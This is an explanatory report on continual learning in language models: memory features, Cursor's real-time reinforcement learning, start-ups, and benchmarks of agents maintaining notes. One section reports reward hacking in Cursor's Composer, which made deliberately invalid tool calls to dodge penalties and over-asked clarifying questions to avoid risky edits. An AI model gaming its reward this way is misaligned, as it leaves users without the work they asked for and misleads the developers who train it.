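# Whether capability limits explain why language models do not yet learn continually after release

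## What is continual learning, and what exactly is missing?

Continual learning means that a system improves through use, keeps those improvements, and does not lose the abilities it already had. People routinely learn this way. An accountant is usually better at the job after a year than after a week, and keeps basic skills such as reading. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not learn this way. Developers train and test them, then release them in a fixed form that conversations with users ordinarily do not change. The technology may not yet be good enough for continual learning, or developers may have other reasons for keeping their models fixed.

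### How a model comes to be fixed

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network influences another. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for lay readers in Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and training adjusts them little by little until the output becomes useful. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, when the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce its errors. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its output, and tasks whose solutions a computer can check, such as programming problems.

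At some point the developer stops training the model and evaluates it. Testers run benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and red-team the model, meaning they try to provoke harmful behaviour on purpose. They test a frozen snapshot, which is one particular setting of all the weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, points out that testers take the results to describe the model that every user will use. That inference holds only if the model stays the same over time and is the same for everybody.

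Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, shows how out of date a model can become while in use. According to its *Claude Fable 5.1* page, Anthropic trained the model on data up to June 2026, released it on 1 September 2026, and will not retire it before 1 September 2027. If a firm uses the model for that whole year, the training data will be about fourteen months old by the end, and under the usual practice nothing the firm did with the model will have changed its weights. The successor, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) also lists its knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so a newer model does not necessarily have newer knowledge of the world.

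Developers can update a snapshot by training its existing weights on new text, with some of the old text mixed in to limit forgetting. Transformer's article overstates the difficulty when it claims that they must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. However, developers do not normally let this training happen automatically as the model is used.

### Where a correction goes

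Suppose someone in a firm's accounts department asks an assistant built on such a model to prepare a payment. The assistant prepares it with one signature, and the user points out that invoices above €10,000 need two. The assistant gets this right for the rest of the conversation, but makes the same mistake in a new conversation the next morning.

The correction worked on the first day because it was in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached. Anthropic gives the size of Fable 5.1's window as one million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly a dozen novels, based on Transformer's estimate that two million tokens equal about 25. When a model adapts to the text in its window while its weights stay fixed, it is doing in-context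 learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in 2020. This can be fast. One sentence from the user changed how the assistant handled every later invoice that day, without changing the model's weights.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so a program has to send the full conversation history with each request. On the tenth turn of a chat, the program resends the previous nine turns, and the model appears to remember them because it processes the whole transcript to produce the next reply. Anthropic also offers, as a trial feature, threads that it stores itself, which expire five minutes after the last request. A new conversation starts with an empty transcript, so the rule about signatures is not in it.

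Praise and complaints in a chat, like corrections, do not change a model's weights. The Transformer article calls this fortunate for now, since hostile users could otherwise use feedback to steer a model towards racism. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The model has extensive knowledge from training and a large context window for the current conversation, but it cannot add what is in the window to that lasting knowledge.

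### A model with a memory

Many products work around this with an external memory, such as a file of notes or a database, which is stored outside the weights and persists between sessions. The scaffold, the program that calls the model and gives it tools, manages this memory so that the model can use it. What a model can do depends a good deal on its scaffold. In its announcement of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that previous Claude models struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with a scaffold that supplied extra tools, while Fable 5 finished the game with a minimal one. Anthropic also reported there that Fable 5 improved its outputs by using its own notes.

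Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, put a model with a memory into one line:

$$y_t \sim f_\theta\big(\phi(o_t, s_t) \oplus \psi(M_t; q_t)\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the output at step $t$, and $\sim$ means that the model draws it with some randomness from a range of possible outputs. The function $f_\theta$ is the language model, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. The current input, such as the user's message, is $o_t$, and $s_t$ is whatever else the system is keeping track of. The function $\phi$ puts the two into a form the model can use. $M_t$ is the external memory at step $t$. The system forms a query $q_t$, and $\psi$ fetches the matching items from the memory. $\oplus$ joins them to the input, in the simplest case by pasting the retrieved text into the context window. After the step, the system may add to the memory, revise it or delete from it, so the next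 step can begin with a different $M$.

The input, query, store and output have a subscript $t$ because they can change from one step to the next, while the weights, $\theta$, have none because they are fixed. Experience can therefore change the output only by changing the text that goes into the model. In the accounts department, the assistant would have to save a note on the first day ("invoices above €10,000 need two signatures"). On the second day, the scaffold would have to find that note when a large invoice arrived and place it in the context window, and the model would have to apply it. The writing side of memory is deciding what to store, in what form, and when to revise or delete it, and the reading side is finding the right item and using it correctly. If either fails, the output is what the frozen model would have produced without the note, or worse if the note is out of date.

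In the formula, retrieved notes reach the model through the context window, so they help only as far as the model can learn from them in context. The store of notes may grow without limit, but only a limited amount fits in the window at once. A weight update would instead replace $\theta$ with $\theta_t$, changing the function itself based on experience gathered after release. This change would work even with an empty window and no notes.

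### A narrow and a broad definition

People who disagree about whether language models learn continually often mean different things by "continual learning". The narrow definition counts only weight updates. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, defines continual learning as a change in a model's weights as a result of deployment. The Transformer article also defines learning as the updating of weights. It compares a chatbot with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

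Some AI safety researchers prefer a broader definition, under which a system is a continual learner if it undergoes any persistent update during deployment, whether to its weights, notes, scaffold or set of tools. This definition is easy to meet, so the interesting question is how effectively a system learns. That depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and skill from those updates, and how well it retains its earlier abilities. Persistence is also a matter of degree. A lesson has to last only as long as it is useful, so a single session that ran for months could qualify even if someone deleted it at the end.

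Pacchiardi and colleagues are broader still, since they count adaptation within an ordinary session. They sort systems by the place where the change happens:

| Type of system | What changes with use | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A model that answers each query independently |
| In-context | The text in the context window | Until the session ends | A chat of several turns |
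| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | A chatbot's memory feature |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the structure of the system around the model | Across sessions | Methods under research |

On this view, continual learning excludes new versions from the developer and one-off training that a user starts, because neither is continuous or automatic. If a model improves only when its developer replaces it, each version stays fixed after release.

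The definition at the head of this section does not specify where the change must happen. It requires lasting improvement without the loss of old abilities, which either a notebook or a weight update could in principle deliver. In a talk by AI Engineer (2026), the speaker likewise says that an evaluation should be able to test context, external memory and weight updates. The speaker adds that retention is not enough, since a system must also revise what it holds when new evidence arrives. For example, an assistant that faithfully stored the two-signature rule but kept applying it after the firm had dropped it would be learning badly despite its good memory.

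### An assistant in its sixth month

The essay on Patel's site notes that employers often say a new employee is not worth the trouble until six months in. So we will imagine that the accounts assistant starts in January, and look at it in June.

Under the narrow definition, the assistant must have different weights in June than in January because of the work it did at this firm. If someone deleted every note and opened an empty context window, the assistant would still ask for two signatures when told to process an invoice. Its weights would also hold some information about which supplier bills twice by mistake and which manager answers only the telephone. The copy of the same product at the firm next door would have changed differently by then. To meet the report's standard for continual learning as well, both copies should still be as good at arithmetic and French as they were in January.

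Under the broad definition, an assistant could learn continually without any change to its weights. By June it might have a few hundred notes, a written month-end procedure that it had corrected several times, and a small program of its own for spotting duplicate invoices. The scaffold would load what was relevant at the start of each task. If the firm deleted this store, it would be back with the assistant it had in January. With the store in place, the firm could fairly say that the assistant had learned the job, provided the work in June really was better. The firm could judge how effective the learning was by checking how many times someone had to explain the signature rule before the assistant remembered it, and whether the assistant removed the note about a supplier that went out of business in March. An assistant with an enormous notes file could do very badly on such checks.

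Another version has no separate memory. The same essay describes the optimists' hope that developers could fit the entire six months into the context window, which would make weight updates unnecessary. The essay argues that this does not scale and that the lessons must go back into the weights.

### What is absent

Most of the disagreement over whether continual learning is "missing" disappears once the missing capability is fully described as *frequent, automatic weight updates from each user's or firm's own experience, in general-purpose frontier models*. Frontier models are the most capable ones that the leading developers offer. Judging by public announcements, none of those developers had released a product with such updates by early December 2026.

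Each part of the description excludes something that already exists. "Frequent" and "automatic" exclude new releases, as well as services that train a model on examples a customer chooses. Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, lets customers adjust Gemini models by training a small set of extra weights on top of the fixed ones. "Each user's or firm's own experience" excludes narrower products that train one shared model on everybody's usage. According to the essay on Patel's site, the model in those products learns the same thing from millions of people, and no one has yet shipped a model that learns different kinds of things for different users. "Weight updates" excludes memory features, which are common.

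Research systems come closer to continual learning, though not as close as headlines suggest. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a paper of 16 November by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, in which an openly available model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model learned from a pool of practice problems, not from work for users, and every session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Nobody had independently replicated the result by 26 November. It is evidence that a model can sometimes find a useful change to its own weights, but it does not show that an assistant can keep improving over months of use.

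Several explanations for the absence are on offer, and more than one could be true.

- Models may write to and read from external memory too poorly for their notes to add up to lasting improvement, so that even the broad kind of continual learning remains weak.
- Weight updates from deployment may do more harm than good, because the useful signal in everyday use is scarce and training on new material can erase earlier abilities, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.
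- Developers may hold back for the sake of safety and evaluation: the computer scientist Yejin Choi, whom Transformer quotes, warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release.
- The obstacle may be cost and product design, including privacy, the short life of each model, and the expense and technical difficulty of updating weights often or separately for each user, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists among the practical limits.
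- Or there may be no real absence to explain, because long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation can do the work of weight updates for most practical purposes, as *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes.

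## Which forms of learning after release are already in use?

Several products already change with use, most of them without new weights. Chat assistants store facts about their users, coding agents read instruction files that grow over time, and developers train later models on some users' conversations. At least one company, Cursor, has updated the weights of a product in use several times a day.

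### Memory in chat products

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice since introducing it in April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes the original version as a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added to the list during conversations, usually only when given a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Entries went stale because nothing updated them after events like the trip had passed.

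In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming, which reads a user's past chats and records what seems useful without being asked. OpenAI kept the saved list because dreaming did not work well enough alone. The current version, released on 4 June 2026 according to Thurrott (2026), is based on dreaming. It can change a note that the user is going to Singapore in July into one that the user went there in July 2026.

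By October 2026, ChatGPT could also draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users do not approve each item in advance, but they can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. The summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again does not delete the original source. To remove a saved fact completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat in which it first came up, and any other copy in files or connected apps. OpenAI turns the new memory off by default in its healthcare product and in regulated workspaces, where an administrator has to make it available.

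Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also carry information from past chats into new ones. The accounts assistant from the previous section could retain the two-signature rule from one chat to the next on any of these products.

### Instructions and notes for coding agents

Coding agents, which read and edit a software project on a programmer's behalf, have a simpler kind of memory. If the project folder contains a file named CLAUDE.md, Anthropic's Claude Code reads it at the start of a session. When the agent keeps making the same mistake, the team can add a correction to the file. Skill files hold longer instructions for a particular job, such as publishing a new version of the software, and the agent loads them when that job comes up. Cursor has a similar feature called rules.

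A person can write these files or ask the agent to do it. Because they are ordinary text, a team can review a proposed change before accepting it, as it would with code. The lesson then applies only to that project or team, not to the agent's other customers.

Agents also keep notes for later use, for example on what they have tried and what remains to be done. An agent can also save what it has learned outside any memory file, for example by rewriting a confusing piece of code it once misread so that the next session reads a clearer version.

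### Conversations as training data

Developers can also use what users type to train the weights of a later model. OpenAI may train on chats and memories from personal ChatGPT accounts while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. By default, it does not train on content from its business, enterprise and education workspaces. If a firm's accounts department corrects the model there, the correction would not normally reach a future model.

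Even a correction from a personal account affects a model slowly, if at all. The developer decides whether to use it, mixes it with data from many other people, and releases the result to everyone as a new model. Jain (2025) writes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers train on fixed datasets or on the work of paid labellers, and release a new model every few months.

### Cursor's Tab model

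Cursor sells a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In September 2025 Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, and users' reactions to its suggestions gave Cursor constant feedback.

Cursor uses this feedback for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high one. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

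$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A model that maximises the reward will therefore stay silent whenever it has less than a one-in-four chance of being right. (The reward in actual use also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

To turn rewards into changes in the weights, Cursor relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

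$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the average reward of a model with weights $\theta$, and the left-hand side is the direction of weight change that raises it fastest. On the right, $s$ is the state of the user's code, $P$ is the range of states that come up in use, $a$ is the model's action, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gives that action, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many cases. Each accepted suggestion moves the weights towards making that suggestion more likely, and each rejected one moves them a third as strongly towards making it less likely.

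The average has to be over actions that the model chose with its current weights, which researchers call *on-policy* data. Each time Cursor changes the weights, it needs new suggestions, because the earlier ones came from the old weights. It gets them by sending each new version to users quickly. In 2025, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of chances to make suggestions, the number accepted probably barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement came from dropping suggestions that people would have rejected. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but the model improved more at judging when to make a suggestion than in its knowledge of programming.

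### How Composer trains on its users

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does larger jobs. It reads files, runs commands and edits code when a user asks. Cursor first trains it in the usual way. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining to improve the model's knowledge of code, followed by reinforcement learning on a large scale. The company then keeps training the model on its use by customers, a process that Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), lay out in some detail:

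1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. One cycle collects billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor's software converts those responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits that the model makes.
3. A training run calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse at anything they cover.
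5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one for users, and the next cycle begins with data from the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This speed again keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, so each cycle needs a lot of data, and a single user's correction has very little influence on the outcome.

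Developers train coding models mainly in simulated environments, which works well. Cursor also trains on real use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. Some researchers are building models that imitate users, but any errors in the imitation carry over into training.

Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which compare outcomes between users given different versions. The tests ran behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the user feedback on which Cursor trains the model, so they are weaker evidence of better programming than an outside test would be.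 The results also do not show whether such gains accumulate over months.

Composer is nonetheless a capable model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that this version scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 69.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In August 2026, Cursor was still advertising that it released an improved version of Composer several times a day.

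It is less certain whether Cursor still does this. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, and the product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) describes a rewritten interface in which users can still choose models from several companies. Cursor's accounts of its training loop predate these changes, so they are good evidence for March to August but only indirect evidence for December.

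### When the reward went wrong

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour the developer did not want. Researchers call this reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer.

In one case, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose. Composer works by calling tools, for example to open a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid, so an invalid call could never lead to a penalty. On a task where Composer was likely to fail, a proper attempt would receive a negative reward on average, while an invalid call would receive none. Under the simplified Tab reward, for example, an attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, so making no attempt is better. Cursor wants Tab to show no suggestion in that situation, but an agent that does nothing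 is no use to someone who has asked it to do a job. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other case was harder to spot. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask some questions, since a request can be ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

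Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will react when it is not. The broken calls fit this argument better than the questions do, because a single clarifying question can seem reasonable to the user. Cursor found that problem by monitoring a figure for all users combined. With a five-hour cycle, a flaw in the reward can also affect customers the same day.

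### Start-ups that sell continual learning

Cursor gives all its users the same Composer model. It said in March that it was exploring versions for particular organisations, and some start-ups' whole business is customising models in this way.

Trajectory, founded about a year ago, has the clearest evidence of customers. Its co-founder Arjun Karanam explained its method in *Continual Learning*, a talk at an event run by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The platform records what a client's agent does and how people respond, and uses this to describe what the agent should do. It then trains an openly available model to match that description and deploys the result. Karanam considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons too noisy to learn from, because people tend to accept an agent's code and discover the fault five changes later. He prefers edits, undos and retries, which often show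 what the right answer would have been.

Some lessons go into the context window or the scaffold around the model instead of the weights. Karanam would train a model on a tool call that keeps failing for everyone, but would leave one user's dislike of a feature in the context window. A fact such as a company's removal from a stock exchange belongs in the scaffold, where the agent can look it up. According to AI Engineer, Trajectory adjusts only the scaffold for clients who use closed models, because they cannot change those models' weights.

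Cursor deals with outdated data by moving quickly, while Trajectory has worked on a training method that can use such data. AI Engineer describes the method as extending Self-Distillation Policy Optimization to records that arrive after the model that produced them has changed. This matters for a client whose users may take days to correct a piece of work.

Pulse 2.0's *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning* lists the legal AI company Harvey and the sales software firm Clay among Trajectory's clients, and repeats the company's claim that some deployments are in production. Trajectory updates its models less often than its marketing suggests. According to MediaPost, it retrains them weekly, and hourly updates or updates after every interaction are still a goal. Inc. Russia reported in November that the company had opened its training platform to the public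 and that its founders insist on keeping people in control of the training. Sequoia led Trajectory's latest funding round, so the talk Sequoia published is not an independent account.

Engram comes closer to the narrow definition of continual learning, at least in ambition. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, said in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they train a separate model for each team on its documents and its conversations with agents. Most of this training updates small sets of extra weights called adapters. Biderman claims that such a model can sometimes answer a question in 100 tokens when the best frontier models would use 100,000, because it does not have to search the company's files first.

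Engram's founders say they are "working with" Notion, Microsoft and Harvey, but that doesn't necessarily mean those firms' customers use the models every day. Lin also says the approach still needs research breakthroughs and new infrastructure, among other things. Engram is therefore better evidence of what investors and partners want than of what is already in use.

Other companies sell training tools and leave more of the process to the customer. Prime Intellect offers a platform for improving agents with data from their use. Inc. Russia lists the company as a rival of Trajectory, along with Applied Compute and Thinking Machines Lab, the maker of Tinker.

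### The frontier developers in autumn 2026

The leading developers continued to issue their general-purpose models as named releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra in late November, and the commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), found that most of the feedback on Astra was negative. He wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wants. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the models needed to be nicer to work with and said OpenAI would prioritise this for upcoming releases. Cursor, by contrast, could have used such complaints to update its model's weights within a day.

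The closest a frontier model came to weight-based learning that autumn was in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Rio Times reports that researchers there had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of the weights of a small model, which raised the small model's score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra's own weights did not change. The University of Illinois preprint released two weeks later, on a model that edited its own weights, recommends that a person approve every model made this way.

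The table lists the forms of learning that a developer or its clients report using. It leaves out Engram, whose models are at an earlier stage.

| Form | What changes | How often | For whom | Who approves the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's saved memories | A list of facts | During chats, often on request | One user | The user can request, edit or delete an entry |
| ChatGPT's dreaming | A summary drawn from past chats and other sources | In the background | One user | Nobody in advance; the user can correct it later |
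| Instruction and skill files | Text files | Whenever someone edits them | One project or team | Whoever maintains the files |
| An agent's own notes | Text files, sometimes the code itself | During the work | One project or user | Often nobody in advance |
| Retraining on chats | The weights of a later model | With new releases, typically months apart | All users | The developer; personal users can opt out of supplying data |
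| Cursor's Tab | The model's weights | Every 1.5 to 2 hours during training (2025) | All Tab users | Cursor |
| Cursor's Composer | All the model's weights | As often as every five hours (2026) | Users of Composer through Auto | Cursor, after automated tests |
| Trajectory | An open model's weights, or the scaffold | Weekly for weights | One client company | People who oversee the training, according to the founders |

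## How well do language models write to external memory?

Language models can often write one useful note, but they do much worse at keeping a set of notes accurate through hundreds of revisions. For example, an accounts assistant may have little trouble saving the rule that invoices above €10,000 need two signatures. Over several months, it would also have to choose which of thousands of other details to save, how briefly to word them, which cases they cover, how to combine them with older notes, and when to change or delete them.

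### The decisions behind a note

The assistant has to decide what to store before it knows what it will be asked. That a supplier responds only to phone calls may not matter for months, until the assistant needs to know it to get a payment through. Storing everything is also risky. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an unreliable observation, once stored, can cause errors in many later decisions.

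Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, measured how much accuracy falls when a language model writes notes without knowing the question they will be used to answer. In their system, RD-Forget, a model extracts the facts relevant to a particular question from a stored history. In one experiment they hid the question from this model, so it had to write general-purpose notes. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 77.9% on questions about a long conversation, from 93.6% to 82.1% on questions about facts that had changed, and from 74% to 56% on questions that combined several such facts. The later steps of the system still had the question, so the losses of 11.5 to 18 points came from the notes. A model that was better at writing notes could anticipate more of the questions, but not all of them.

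The model also has to work out what its reader will already know, since the reader is a copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this requires the model to separate what it has just learned from what it knew all along, and to predict how the copy will react to the note. For example, the note doesn't need to explain what an invoice is, but it does need to describe how the work was done in March, because the copy couldn't follow an instruction to "do it the way we did in March".

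Repeatedly summarizing an agent's history can lose important details, a problem that Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls summarization drift. Du imagines an agent that has 50 exchanges a day and regularly condenses its history. After a week, the 350 exchanges have been summarized at least three times. An instruction given once on the first day, never to call the production database directly, may survive the first summary but be gone by the third. Summaries tend to keep what comes up often, so they can drop an important instruction that came up only once.

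A note also needs to state when it applies, and the writer has usually seen too few cases to know. If a user corrects the date format in three documents, the assistant might reasonably note that the user prefers day/month/year, but perhaps all three documents were for the London office. Merging notes raises the same difficulty. If the assistant merges them too early, it may turn a coincidence into a rule, and if it waits too long, it is left with many separate notes. Some systems wait until a topic ends or similar events recur, but their designers set these triggers in advance, and the systems do not adjust them based on results.

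Finally, when a new fact contradicts an old note, the note may always have been wrong, the world may have changed, or the two may apply in different circumstances. Suppose the firm raises its two-signature limit to €15,000 in May. The old limit is now wrong for a new invoice but still right for an auditor's question about April. The assistant would also have to correct every summary and procedure it had based on the old limit.

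### What happens when a model keeps rewriting its notes

Many agent systems revise their notes after every task, which can make them worse at problems they could already solve. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without notes. The researchers then showed it the correct solutions one at a time and had it revise its notes after each, going through the set repeatedly. By the tenth round, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

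A fall from 100% exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model happened to get right. They also ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least sometimes. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass through the set and 38.5% after ten, a loss of 20 points even though the notes were taken on correct answers. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one system's success rate was 0.64 with notes drawn from 8 examples but 0.20 with notes drawn from 128, the same as with no notes.

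Zhang and colleagues trace the decline to three kinds of error:

- The model groups tasks that look alike but work differently, as if the assistant filed expense claims with invoices.
- It drops the conditions attached to a lesson, so the lesson interferes with neighbouring tasks.
- When it sees many near-copies of one task, it writes notes that fit only those copies.

Keeping the raw record avoids much of this. Agents that could keep an original episode, delete it or condense it into a lesson mostly kept the originals, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense. Agents that could not condense did as well as those that had the choice. But a raw record grows without limit, and an agent that never generalises will not recognise a familiar problem in a new form.

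Condensing notes does sometimes work. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an agent's notes in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household. A note on using a desk lamp began as a description of one concrete operation and became a general procedure as tasks with different objects supported it. The agent also ran out of moves before finding an apple and a potato. After finding such objects in later episodes, it revised its notes to attribute the earlier failures to the number of moves searching takes. These are selected examples from one run, so they show that a model can revise its notes sensibly but not how often it does.

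### Replacing facts that have changed

The best-known test of whether agents can replace outdated facts is part of MemoryAgentBench, which Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, designed to test memory as it builds up. Tests of long-text reading usually give the model the whole text together with the question. MemoryAgentBench instead feeds the agent chunks of 512 or 4,096 tokens, each with an instruction to memorise it, and asks its questions only after the last chunk. It has 2,071 questions on histories of roughly 100,000 to 1.4 million tokens, and covers four competencies:

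- *accurate retrieval*, or finding a particular fact;
- *test-time learning*, or picking up a new task from examples, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories;
- *long-range understanding*, for example summarising a novel;
- *selective forgetting*, or replacing information that a later fact contradicts.

In the selective forgetting test, the agent reads a long numbered list in which some later facts contradict earlier ones, with instructions to use the higher-numbered fact when two conflict. The newer facts are false in the real world, so the agent cannot answer from its training. Some questions need only one fact, such as the country where a tool was created, while others require combining facts, such as the place where a person's spouse died. If the agent uses the outdated fact about whom the person married, it will look up the wrong person's place of death.

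On the full list of about 262,000 tokens, no system got more than 28% of the chain questions right, and only GPT-5-mini scored above 7%. Products that wrote their own memory did badly even on questions about single facts. The table also gives scores for shorter lists and newer models.

| Model and memory | Length of list (tokens) | Single facts | Chains of facts | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
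| GPT-5-mini, list in context | 262,000 | 78% | 28% | Hu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 262,000 | 18% | 2% | Hu and colleagues |
| o4-mini, list in context | 32,000 | 61% | 14% | Hu and colleagues |
| o4-mini, list in context | 6,000 | 100% | 80% | Hu and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 with ACE | 6,000 | – | 41% | Li and Li |
| GPT-5.6-Luna with ACE | 6,000 | – | 51% | Li and Li |
| GPT-5.6-Luna with RD-Forget | 6,000 | – | 74% and 77% in two runs | Li and Li |

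In ACE, the model maintains and edits a "playbook" of lessons as it works. With ACE, GPT-5.6-Luna did worse on the short list than the older o4-mini had done by simply reading the list. The two teams used different procedures, so the comparison is rough, but a newer model does not solve the problem by itself. RD-Forget does better partly because it keeps every fact in an archive and selects from them after seeing the question, which avoids the hardest decision, choosing what to keep before the question is known.

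Retrieving single facts from short lists is now close to solved. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports that six memory systems scored 100% on this task at both 6,000 and 32,000 tokens. The test checked whether the right answer was among a system's top ten search results, which could also include the outdated fact. The paper therefore argues that the benchmark tests whether a system can find the new fact, not whether it can remove the old one. *CMI-Mem* (2026) found that the scoring method also has a sizeable effect on how systems rank on the benchmark as a whole.

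Deleting outdated facts can make a model more accurate, but it can also make it less accurate if the system misjudges which facts are outdated. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) wrote 530 artificial questions, each with about ten stored statements, some of them out of date. When the system had correct labels for which statements were out of date and deleted those, the accuracy of three models rose by 17.5 to 23.4 points. When Vinayaka made half of the labels wrong on a subset of 204 questions, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points compared with keeping everything. Deletion broke even when between 67% and 76% of the labels were right, depending on the model.

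Deleting current facts by mistake did more harm than keeping outdated ones. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Vinayaka introduced one type of error at a time, at a rate of 20%. When the errors left outdated facts in place, the cleaned-up memory still beat the full one by 18 points. When they removed current facts, the advantage fell to 4.7 points, which is within the margin of error. A model that has both an outdated fact and its replacement may still choose correctly, but it cannot use a fact that is gone. Mem0, a widely used memory product, scored 48.0% on 102 of the questions, compared with 57.8% when the model was given every statement. Bad deletions may not fully explain this gap, because Mem0 also had to search its store.

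### Notes in prose and notes in code

Writing notes in a form that a computer can check is one way to catch bad ones. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, studied this with 25 games. ARC-AGI-3 gives the player a grid of coloured cells and a few unnamed actions, with no instructions. Each game has several levels, and both the layout and the way to win can change between levels. The player has to work out which lessons hold for the whole game and which held only for the previous level.

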